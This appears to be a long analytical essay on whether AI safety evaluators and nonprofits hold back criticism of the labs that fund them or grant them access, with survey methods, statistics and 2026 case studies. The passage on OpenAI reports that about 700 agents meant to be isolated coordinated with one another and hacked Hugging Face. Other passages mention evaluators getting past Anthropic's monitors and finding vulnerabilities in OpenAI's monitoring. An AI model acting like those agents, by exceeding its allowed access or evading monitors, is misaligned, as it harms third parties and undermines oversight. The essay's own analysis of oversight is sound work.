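Funding can also influence which topics a field studies, even if every paper is honest. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this effect, mostly in health. The 19 studies that compared research topics across different sponsors showed that companies favored work on things they could sell, such as drugs, over questions that might matter as much to public health but offered no product.

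Funding choices can have a large effect on public debate. If a company funds nine studies of how to make its product safer and nobody funds a study of whether people should use it at all, readers will find nine careful papers written on the assumption that people will use it. No author has hidden anything, and reviewers who checked the papers for biased conclusions would find none, because the bias comes from the absence of the study that nobody funded.

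Technology companies fund much of the academic research on AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies, and the same was true of faculty who worked on AI ethics. The paper compares this to the tobacco industry's use of academic funding to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

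The comparison with tobacco companies goes further than the study's data. The study counted how many academics had taken technology companies' money but did not test whether taking it changed what they wrote. Technology companies are also natural funders of computer science, whereas a tobacco company had little reason to fund research on lung disease except to protect itself. The study shows that many AI researchers have a potential conflict of interest, and the medical evidence gives us reason to take that seriously.

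Dependence on AI companies may affect which questions AI safety organizations study more than what they conclude, and the effect on questions may also be harder to see. When a lab gives an evaluator access to test whether a model can write malicious code, the evaluator will report on malicious code, and may be completely frank about alarming results. But if labs readily support work on monitoring and dangerous capabilities, and seldom support work on whether they should slow down, the field will produce much more work on monitoring and dangerous capabilities. Only some of that would be anticipatory compliance, since many researchers would choose those topics anyway.

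A lab also has legitimate reasons to support research on some questions over others. It can give outsiders models to test, but it has no special ability to help someone write about international treaties. Some philanthropists fund that work instead.

### What carries over to AI safety

Chaves and colleagues warn that fear can silence organizations even where punishment is rare, which should hold for AI safety groups too. Their reassuring finding, that funded charities stay politically active, applies less well to these groups because it comes mostly from organizations whose main work isn't political, such as churches, clinics and training centers. A food bank can do its main job without commenting on the welfare minister. An outside evaluator's main job is to judge the company it depends on, so it faces pressure to stay silent in nearly every report. The evaluator also loses more by keeping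 quiet, because its reputation depends on candor. Chaves and colleagues guessed that their finding would hold for organizations that exist mainly to campaign, but they left that for others to test.

Charities can usually replace a funder more easily than an evaluator can replace a lab. The nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul could seek money from city, county, state and federal governments and from private donors. An evaluator that loses access to Anthropic's unreleased models can't get them from OpenAI, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The charity research is therefore a better guide to dependence on money than on access. METR, for instance, takes no money from labs, so fear of losing a lab's grant can't explain anything it leaves out.

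Labs also need evaluators less than many government agencies need charities. In a study of New York State that Chaves and colleagues cite, public agencies and nonprofits reported almost identical levels of dependence on each other. An agency with a legal duty to provide a service may have no one but a charity to run it. A lab benefits from outside testing because customers and lawmakers are more likely to believe a respected outsider's results. But it has its own testing staff and can release a model without outside testing unless a law or contract requires it.

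AI safety organizations also have closer social ties to the companies they watch than charities have to the officials who fund them. Charity directors get to know those officials but seldom share an office with them, train under them or hope to work for them soon, all of which are common in AI safety. If conformity causes some of the field's silence, studies that measure only money will miss that effect.

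The medical research is a closer match in one way, because a company lets outsiders study its own product and has a lot to gain from a good result. But a drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it and owns the data, whereas METR kept control of its conclusions in its 2026 exercise. Medical researchers can also compare thousands of trials, some funded by companies and some not. There are too few AI evaluators for that, and hardly anyone can evaluate an unreleased model without the company's help, so there is no independent group for comparison.

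Like AI evaluators, scholars who study China and financial analysts depend on access they can't get elsewhere. The scholars need permission to do research in China, and the analysts need company managers to talk to them. Both groups are probably a better comparison than charities for the risks an evaluator faces.

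## How to tell self-censorship from agreement

Researchers can count the criticisms that an AI safety organization publishes, but not the ones it decides not to publish. A group that says nothing about a lab may be afraid to criticize it, agree with it, or be busy. To tell which, researchers need to know what the group believes and why it kept quiet.

### Ten signatures from a hundred groups

Suppose someone asks 100 groups to sign a letter criticizing a lab, and 10 sign. The table gives two invented explanations for that result.

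| | If 40 groups agree with the letter | If 20 groups agree with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and sign | 10 | 10 |
| Agree but stay silent from fear | 15 | 5 |
| Agree but stay silent for other reasons | 15 | 5 |
| Disagree | 60 | 80 |
| Share of the 90 non-signers who are afraid | 17% | 6% |

The published letter would have the same ten names in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it whether removing the fear would add 15 signatures or only 5.

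An honest poll of the groups' opinions would help, but it wouldn't show why groups that agreed with the letter didn't sign it. If it found that 40 groups agreed, 30 of them must have had some other reason not to sign. Fear could explain anywhere from none of the refusals, if all 30 had a policy against joint letters, to a third of them, if all 30 were afraid.

A director can also have several reasons at once, such as disliking one sentence of the letter and worrying about a grant. It then helps to ask whether the group would have signed if it had been certain that the lab would not react. Nobody can observe that directly, so the tests below use situations close to it.

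### Private and public opinions

The most obvious test is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. This goes further than self-censorship. A director who thinks a lab's safety plan is reckless self-censors by declining to comment, but falsifies a preference by calling the plan a thoughtful step forward.

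Kuran used the idea to explain why regimes that look popular can collapse with little warning. In his account, each person will dissent openly once enough others have, and people differ in how many others they need. Suppose ten directors all privately think a lab is reckless. One will speak alone, another needs one person to have spoken already, another needs two, and so on up to nine. The first director's criticism leads the second to speak, then the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the director who needed one predecessor needed two instead, only the first would speak, even though all ten would still privately think the lab is reckless.

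*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) mentions a historical case that fits this pattern. In some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall, small early protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others shared their dislike of the regime.

A gap between a group's private and public statements is good evidence that it is holding back only if the private statements are sincere, and we can't assume they are. The same researcher might complain about Anthropic over dinner with campaigners and defend it over lunch with its staff, agreeing with whoever is present. People also exaggerate in conversation and choose their words more carefully in print, because they know that readers will check them.

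Evidence of someone's private view is stronger if they expressed the same view to people who wanted opposite answers, or wrote it down before they had a reason to impress anyone. If someone called a lab's monitoring inadequate in an internal memo in 2025, that would be more convincing than if they said so to a critic of the lab the day after a public scandal.

### Before and after dependence changes

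An organization's needs change over time, so its statements from when it depended on a company can be compared with those from when it didn't. If an evaluator kept quiet for fear of losing access, it should become more critical once it no longer needs that access, and less critical when it needs it again.

Other things also change when a group stops depending on a lab. Suppose an evaluator published two criticisms of a lab in the last year it depended on that lab and six in the following year, while similar groups whose dependence had not changed went from two to five. On these invented figures, independence explains at most one of the four extra criticisms, and the lab's own conduct may explain the rest. Any comparison that includes the autumn of 2026 needs this correction, since Anthropic gave its critics a good deal of new material in those months.

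An organization's opinions can also change before its dependence does. A group may give up its access because it has become more critical, or a lab may end the relationship for that reason. A fairer test would compare what many groups said before and after their dependence changed on the same known date, for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

One such change is coming in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will first be able to give away most of their shares. Researchers could compare groups that hope for this money with groups that refuse it, such as METR, whose rules forbid accepting it. They would need to start the comparison well before the stock market listing, because a group that expects donations in 2027 may have softened its writing in 2026.

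In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander (2026) used this kind of reasoning on a different accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI for profit. He pointed out that the leaders who now give these warnings were already giving them when they had no company to profit from, and that many had started before they joined the field. That is strong evidence against their financial stake having produced the warnings. It doesn't show whether the stake also led them to drop other things they used to say, which is the possibility that matters for self-censorship. To find out, someone would have to search their older writing for criticisms they later stopped making.

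Alexander also compared people who work for AI companies with people who don't. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey shows that concern about AI is common among people with no company to promote. But comparing two groups is weaker evidence than comparing the same people at two different times, because those who join AI companies may have thought differently from the start.

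### Before and after leaving a job

People who leave a job have fewer reasons to be careful, so their statements afterward may show what they had been holding back. In the best-known recent case, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

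Coxon's warning would be evidence of earlier self-censorship only if he had believed the same things while at Anthropic and kept them from the public for fear of the consequences. He may instead have reached his conclusion shortly before he resigned and acted on it at once. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic that summer, described something closer to a change of mind, since he saw the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he had left. Messages or notes written before a resignation could show whether the person already held the opinion they later made public.

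People who leave are also an unrepresentative sample of employees. Contented employees mostly stay, and those who leave to start a company or have a child seldom publish a statement. If two of the forty people who leave an organization in a year denounce it, reporters will call those two. Public statements from former employees can show that some people had serious objections, but not how common those objections were.

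A former employee's silence is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's exit terms used to threaten departing employees' equity if they criticized the company, so people who kept quiet out of fear would have looked the same as people who had no complaints. OpenAI has dropped those terms, but according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also still apply after a person leaves.

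In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained about those agreements in an open letter. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked companies not to enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Some signatories wrote that they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The Hill reported that six of the thirteen withheld their names. Since they agreed with the letter enough to sign it, their anonymity is fairly good evidence that something other than disagreement kept their names off it. We can't tell from this whether they feared their employer, a former employer's lawyers, or attention from strangers.

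These people all worked at labs, and lab employees have different reasons for caution from the staff of outside organizations. A more relevant test would follow people who leave an evaluator. If those who move to a university become franker about the labs while those who move to a lab become quieter, fear of losing access or harming a career becomes a more likely explanation. Agreement could still explain why the second group became quieter, because people who approve of a lab are more likely to join it.

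### Labs an organization needs and labs it does not

An evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to go easy on the labs that provide that access, but not on other labs. So we could compare how it writes about similar conduct at both kinds of lab. If it calls a partner lab's delayed safety report "disappointing" but another lab's similar delay "irresponsible", dependence is one possible reason for the difference.

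An evaluator may also criticize its partner lab less because that lab really is more careful. Labs that give outsiders access may be the safer ones, and an evaluator that has seen a lab's safeguards may have grounds for trust that it can't publish. We can partly correct for this by comparing two evaluators that depend on different labs.

Suppose evaluator A depends on lab X, evaluator B depends on lab Y, and readers who don't know who wrote each report rate its harshness from 0 to 10.

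| | Harshness toward lab X | Harshness toward lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A, which needs X | 4 | 7 |
| Evaluator B, which needs Y | 6 | 5 |

Each evaluator is gentler toward the lab it needs, A toward lab X by three points and B toward lab Y by one. If X were simply the better company, both evaluators should be gentler toward X. Averaging the two gaps cancels out any real difference between the labs and any general tendency of one evaluator to write more harshly, which leaves two points of leniency toward the lab each evaluator works with.

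Even this figure could have an innocent cause. Each evaluator knows more about its own partner, and people may judge a decision more gently when they understand the reasons for it. Evaluators might also be too harsh on the other lab rather than too lenient on their partner, especially if attacking a rival pleases the partner. There may also be too few cases to make the comparison. METR had access to internal models from four of the largest developers in early 2026, so there are few frontier labs it doesn't depend on for access.

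### Drafts and published reports

Drafts are the best evidence of what an organization would have said without self-censorship. Suppose an organization writes in a draft that a lab's monitoring is inadequate, a colleague comments that the lab will be upset, and the organization changes "is inadequate" to "has room for improvement" before publishing. The draft and the comment show both the opinion and the reason for withholding it.

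Without such a comment, a change of wording is weak evidence of self-censorship. Good editors remove many unchecked claims from drafts, and a lab that reads a draft may point out a mistake. The most effective self-censorship doesn't show up in drafts at all, because an author who expects trouble never writes the claim down.

Comparing different kinds of edit would be more informative than examining any single edit. METR said that the unflattering claims it dropped from its 2026 report were weak and of little relevance. An organization that applies this standard evenly should be just as willing to drop flattering claims of the same quality. If an auditor found 20 weak claims of each kind in an evaluator's drafts, and the evaluator had removed 15 of the unflattering ones but only 5 of the flattering ones, a concern for accuracy could not explain the difference. The auditor would still not know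 whether the evaluator had acted out of fear or out of fondness for the lab.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI safety organization, or one of how such an organization treats different labs. Drafts often contain confidential information, so an outsider would need permission from the organization, and probably from the lab, to read them.

### Asking people anonymously

Researchers could survey the staff of AI safety organizations on whether they have held back criticism of a lab, and why. No such survey appears to have been published, though two projects have covered related subjects.

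AIWI, a nonprofit that works for employee protections in AI, has been running an anonymous survey on barriers to speaking up, which it developed with Coventry University. The survey covers employees of six AI companies rather than outside organizations, and AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have released results. AIWI tells participants that it won't compare or rank companies, which removes one motive for exaggerating. Its privacy promises are less consistent, which might well deter a nervous employee who notices. AIWI says on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors.

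The other project does address safety organizations. In *“Prestige Tax”*, a call for participants, a group called the Institute for Classical Dialogue asks junior and mid-level staff at organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research what they withhold and why. But it focuses on silence inside teams, for example when a junior researcher doesn't dare ask a famous colleague a basic question. Someone who stays silent in meetings for that reason could still be willing to criticize Anthropic in print.

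A better survey would have to overcome respondents' caution about the survey itself. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers to a sensitive question only when they have in mind a person or group who they think could find out or guess their answer, believe they know which answer that person or group would prefer, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one.

All four could easily hold for an evaluator's staff. They might think of their contacts at a lab, know that those contacts would rather not hear complaints, and worry about the next project. They might also suspect that, in a field this small, anyone could identify "a senior researcher at an evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley" from a table of results. Of the four, the survey's designers can do most about this last one, by asking for few personal details and publishing only totals.

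### The list experiment

Researchers can also use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of ordinary statements, such as "I have worked in government" or "I changed jobs in the past two years", and reports how many are true, without saying which. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have kept a criticism of an AI lab to myself because I feared its reaction".

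Because the groups were chosen at random, the ordinary statements should be true of both about equally often. Any difference in the average count must come from the added statement. If the averages are 2.1 without it and 2.5 with it, the difference of 0.4 implies that the sensitive statement is true of about 40% of respondents. No individual has admitted to anything, since a person who answers "three" could mean any three.

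This protection makes the result very imprecise. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how widely individual counts vary), the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 12% to 68%. The result of a 200-person survey would thus be consistent with self-censorship being fairly rare or affecting two-thirds of the field.

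Even 200 respondents may be hard to find. The research organization GovAI invited 92 leading experts on the safety and governance of advanced AI to take a survey, and 51 replied, according to GovAI's *New Survey*. GovAI asked them how labs should behave, not whether they felt free to criticize labs. In a list experiment with 51 respondents and the same spread of answers, an estimate of 40% would have an interval from below zero to about 95%, which is too wide to be useful.

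Blair and colleagues calculated that a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The direct question may be biased, so the choice between the two methods depends on how much people lie when asked openly. According to the paper's *Errata*, a survey of 1,000 people should use a list experiment only if dishonest answers would shift the direct result by more than 5.6 percentage points. The same formula gives a threshold of about 12.5 points for 200 people and 25 points for 51.

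Answers rarely shift that much. Blair and colleagues collected list experiments from three decades and compared the results with answers to direct questions on the same subjects. The gap was typically under 10 points, and for some subjects, including racial and religious prejudice, they could not distinguish it from zero. It was larger under authoritarian governments, the setting for which they mention Kuran's idea. People there overstated their support for the regime by an average of 14 points in the studies where researchers expected overstatement.

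For a field as small as AI safety, then, a direct question with convincing anonymity would probably be more accurate than a list experiment. The 10-point figure measures how much people distort their answers to a survey, where they usually have some privacy, so it doesn't show how many would hesitate to attack a company publicly under their own name.

Researchers can make list experiments more precise by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one, which roughly halves the variance. In the example with 200 people, that would narrow the interval to between 20% and 60%. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes asking the direct question as well. People who admit to the sensitive behavior can be believed, so the list experiment is needed only to estimate how common the behavior is among the rest. Blair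 and colleagues report that this reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in the cases the method's inventors tried.

The technique also relies on respondents' effort and trust. The *svyExps methods guide* warns that some people give a number that seems reasonable instead of counting the statements, and that others doubt the survey is anonymous despite its design. That doubt is sometimes justified, because someone for whom every statement is true reveals this by reporting the maximum. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) tested the assumptions behind list experiments and found violations in most of the applications it examined.

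A Kenyan example from Blair and colleagues suggests that a survey of safety organizations should ask whether company support influenced what they wrote, as well as whether they received it. After the 2007 election, researchers asked 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying, using both direct questions and lists. The two methods gave similar results when people were asked whether they had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher figure when they were asked whether the money had influenced their vote. People seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but not that it worked. Safety organizations may be similar. METR discloses its free use of models, and Apollo Research discloses its fees, but these disclosures don't show whether the support affected what anyone wrote.

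### How much weight Hendrycks's report can bear

Dan Hendrycks reported that many safety groups privately agreed with *The MisAnthropic Statement* but were afraid to sign it. His report compares the groups' private and public opinions, but we know almost nothing about how he learned the private ones.

We don't know how many groups the Center for AI Safety approached or how it chose them. If it asked 15 organizations that it expected to be sympathetic and 10 gave this answer, it could fairly say "many", but we would learn little about the rest of the field. In the earlier example, an organizer could have said "many" if 15 of the 100 groups were afraid, and perhaps also if 5 were. Suppose the chance of hearing such a report is 90% if 15 were afraid and 60% if 5 were. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to 60%, a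 small move in the direction Hendrycks suggests.

It is also unclear what it means for a group to agree. The sign-up form for *The MisAnthropic Statement* asks for a person's full name and makes affiliation optional, so people sign as individuals rather than on behalf of organizations. An evaluator with 30 employees may have 10 who think Anthropic is reckless, 10 who think it is the best of the labs and 10 with no settled view. If Hendrycks spoke to one of the first 10, he might have concluded that the evaluator agreed.

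People may also agree with only part of the text. Its introduction says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, but the statement condemns Anthropic alone. It also goes beyond describing the company's conduct and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". A director who shared Mowshowitz's opinion, that Anthropic may be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough, could truthfully tell Hendrycks "I agree with a lot of this" without intending to endorse that phrase. Blair and colleagues assume in their theory that each respondent has one true answer for a survey to uncover, but many people may not have one when a text makes several claims at once.

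The people Hendrycks asked also had reasons to overstate their agreement. He leads a prominent organization in their field, had helped to organize the statement, and hoped they would sign. The four conditions for a distorted answer apply to a conversation with him as much as to one with a lab, although disappointing him may lead to nothing worse than an awkward moment. "I agree with you, but I can't risk the relationship" is a kind way to turn down a colleague, because it lets the speaker avoid an argument about the text and blame somebody else.

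A few such excuses could distort his impression a lot. Imagine that 20 groups declined to sign. Six of them agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign, and told him so. Seven of the other 14 gave the same explanation out of politeness. Hendrycks would have honestly reported hearing it from 13 groups, though it was true of only six. The error could also go the other way, because a director who was afraid of Anthropic might not have trusted Hendrycks enough to say so and might have told him instead that the statement was badly written.

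Preference falsification can therefore favor either side. If an Anthropic employee reported that many safety groups privately admired the company and thought the statement unfair, we should also ask which groups were consulted, what they were agreeing with, and whether they were being polite to someone whose help they might need. The two reports could describe the same groups.

Hendrycks also had something to gain from what he reported, since it made a campaign led by his own center look more popular than its list of names suggested. This is a reason to want more detail, but it doesn't justify assuming that he made it up. He was better placed than almost anyone to hear such explanations, and they fit with METR's admission that relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions and with Zach Stein-Perlman's view that people often avoid criticizing labs for fear of the consequences.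 At least some groups probably agreed with most of the statement but kept their names off it because they were afraid, though we can't tell from his report how many did.

He could narrow the range without identifying anyone by publishing how many groups the center asked, what it asked them, and how many gave each reason for declining. A neutral person could then ask the same groups in confidence whether they would have signed if their names had stayed secret, an option the form does not appear to offer, and whether they would sign an equally harsh statement about a lab they need nothing from. If a group said yes to both, it would be hard to explain its refusal by agreement with Anthropic or a dislike of joint statements. A group that said no to both probably had objections that had little to do with fear.

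## How likely critics are to lose access

Few public cases show how a lab treated an outside critic. None of the cases below shows a lab cutting off an evaluator over something the evaluator published, but they involve only a handful of critics, most of whom had little to lose.

| Critic and criticism | What the critic depended on | What followed | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, objections to an Anthropic risk report, May 2026 | Anthropic's models, internal information and free tokens | More projects at Anthropic, with deeper access | Good, but for one well-known evaluator |
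| METR and Redwood Research, investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Permission to work on site at OpenAI | No new project clearly begun by early November | Weak, because little time had passed |
| Alan Chan and Sam Manning, remarks on labs' safeguards, September 2026 | Co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Very weak |
| Nathan Calvin, complaints about Anthropic, October 2026 | Nothing known | A long, polite public reply from Dario Amodei | Good, but says little about groups that need access |
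| Nonprofits critical of OpenAI, 2025 | Little or nothing | Subpoenas from OpenAI | Good for the subpoenas, but the motive is disputed |
| MIRI, support for outside pressure on labs, date unknown | Use of the Constellation office | Constellation reportedly withdrew it | Weak and second-hand |
| Center for AI Safety, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Possibly future donations from Anthropic's staff | Too soon to tell | None yet |

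### METR and Anthropic

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence to go on.

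Anthropic seems to have accepted some of this, since METR expected the company to revise the public report in line with an updated review. METR still directed readers to its original review, which assessed Anthropic's first version of the report.

METR and Anthropic kept working together, and five months after its objections METR had more access to Anthropic than before. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late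 October, and interviewed employees about fifteen times.

Anthropic had its own reasons to keep working with METR. In September it had committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Dropping the best-known evaluator in the field a few weeks later would have looked bad.

METR had also agreed with Anthropic on the main point. In May it accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. We can conclude that Anthropic tolerates published disagreement about its evidence,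 but we don't know how it would treat an evaluator that declared one of its models too dangerous to use.

A lab can also reduce an evaluator's access without ending it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, so it can't have been punishing METR for one. It may have worried about what METR would find, or decided that the numbers were too sensitive to share.

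METR publicly criticized the redactions, while noting that doing so could affect its future access to companies. So even an evaluator with unusually good access did not consider that access secure.

Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. This is some evidence of restraint by Anthropic, although reviewers who know about a veto may avoid writing anything that would provoke it.

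### OpenAI and its critics

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and found that roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had coordinated with one another. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, but the hack was already public, and the company stood to gain from an account that outsiders would trust.

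In October METR published another report about OpenAI, on a three-week test of its internal monitoring that had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI invited METR back after the August investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, the vulnerabilities were in the monitoring system as it existed on and before July 21, so OpenAI may have agreed to the test before METR published the investigation. METR's list, which runs to November 5, has no OpenAI project that clearly began after the investigation was published. This ten-week gap is little evidence that METR lost access, since arranging such a project can take months.

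OpenAI's treatment of campaign groups in 2025 is the best-documented case of a lab doing something that burdened its critics. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, then its general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

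Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. Those concerns could justify questions about Musk's money, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill to defend itself against him. Some of the groups also said they had nothing to do with Musk.

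Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time that a group with a few employees can hardly spare. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project after it received one. These groups had no model access or credits to lose, so the case shows that a lab can make criticism expensive even for organizations that don't depend on it. The case doesn't show how OpenAI treats an evaluator, which the company can exclude much more easily by not working with it again.

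Calvin kept speaking out after the subpoenas, and in October 2026 he criticized Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, called him constructive and honest, and said that "something would be wrong" if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. A public reply like this from a chief executive makes open retaliation more embarrassing. But Amodei doesn't personally choose which evaluators Anthropic works with or which fellows it hires, and praising a critic is much less risky for a company than sharing confidential data with one.

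Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, had a little more to lose than Calvin. They had just published a paper on the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the next day Chan and Manning told journalists in Washington that labs often ran their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. Chan said labs could not be completely trusted to report on the safety of their models.

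Chan and Manning spoke only after the paper had appeared, when their co-authors could no longer withdraw from it. The problem they described was also partly public already, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each acknowledged running models without some safeguards in the tests that led to the summer's hacks. It is not known whether either company reacted. If Pachocki and Clark don't join the next GovAI paper, Chan and Manning may never learn whether their remarks were the reason.

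The Center for AI Safety took a much greater risk by leading the November statement against Anthropic, but less than three weeks have passed since then. Decisions about grants and invitations usually take longer than that, so the center's experience is not yet useful evidence of how likely critics are to lose access.

### Funders, offices and peers

A critic can also lose money, office space or friends because of people outside the labs. Those losses may hurt as much, but a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI not to retaliate would do nothing to prevent them.

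METR's funders, at least, do not seem to mind what it publishes. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, during which it objected to Anthropic's report and described getting past the company's monitors. Most of its money comes from philanthropists who presumably want an evaluator to find problems. The same donors might give much less to a group that campaigns for a pause.

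Even then, their reason for refusing would matter. A funder that has never supported campaigns for a pause, as Raymond Douglas says of Coefficient Giving, may be following its own view of what works. It penalizes criticism only if it would otherwise have supported a group but declined because of what the group said about a lab. Applicants have trouble telling which is happening, and both give them a reason to be cautious.

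Douglas alleged, second-hand, that Constellation withdrew MIRI's access to its shared office. He gave no date and did not say who had told him. An account from either organization would help verify this, as would any written explanation from Constellation at the time. If Douglas is right, Constellation penalized MIRI for its strategy. Nothing he wrote suggests that a lab asked it to, although Constellation might have wanted to keep its lab tenants comfortable.

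Peers can also penalize people for speaking. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that an episode involving an organization called Resolution would not make him any less vocal, but he thought such episodes made it "fraught" for researchers who are younger or less independently wealthy to pursue the truth wherever it led. He was writing about freedom of inquiry in general rather than criticism of a lab, but his comment is relevant here because the reaction of someone who can safely ignore a penalty may not show how it affects others.

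### Penalties that leave no trace

The public cases could make criticism look safer than it is, because organizations that expect punishment may stay silent. Suppose 40 organizations have something critical to say. Twenty need little from the labs and run a 1% risk of a serious penalty if they speak, while the other 20 depend heavily on a lab and run a 20% risk. If only the first 20 speak, there is an 82% chance that none is penalized. Observers would then see 20 critics and no penalties, although the other 20 would face a 20% risk if they spoke. Finding more critics like the first 20 would not reveal that higher risk.

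Organizations might also stay silent because they fear a risk that doesn't exist, and never find out because they never speak. If the record contains no critics who depend on AI companies, the risk could be real or imagined.

Critics also can't always tell when they have been penalized. An evaluator knows when a lab cancels its contract, but may never hear about a project that went to someone else. A trainee who gets no interview won't know whether the recruiter had read their essay criticizing the company. If critics could detect only a third of the penalties they suffered, the true risk would be three times the risk they reported.

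Critics can also see retaliation where there was none. Suppose a lab refuses 30% of requests for access because its engineers are busy. If twenty critics each made a request, the lab would refuse six on average even if it knew nothing about their criticism, and some of those six might well conclude that the lab was punishing them. Eight refusals would not be good evidence of retaliation either, because chance alone would produce eight or more about 23% of the time.

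To tell whether labs refuse access because of criticism or for other reasons, we would need to know how often they refuse similar organizations that have not criticized them. The labs have that information but little reason to publish it. Evaluators could collect part of it by recording each request, the answer, and any reason the lab gave. A shared record of 200 requests might reveal a pattern that no evaluator could see from its own requests alone.

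### What twenty unpunished critics would show

Even a perfect record of visible penalties would leave a lot of uncertainty in a field this small. Suppose 20 critics depended on a lab, each ran the same risk *p* of losing access, and none lost it. If their fates were independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the result, we set this chance equal to 5%:

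(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

With 95% confidence, the risk could therefore be as high as about 14%, well above the 4% at which silence became the better choice in the earlier invented example. Ruling out a risk of 4% with the same confidence would take 74 critics who all kept their access, because 74 is the smallest *n* for which 0.96ⁿ is no more than 0.05. There probably aren't that many organizations that depend on a frontier lab for access and have publicly criticized it.

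If one of the 20 critics had lost access, the range would widen further, and the risk could be as high as about 22%.

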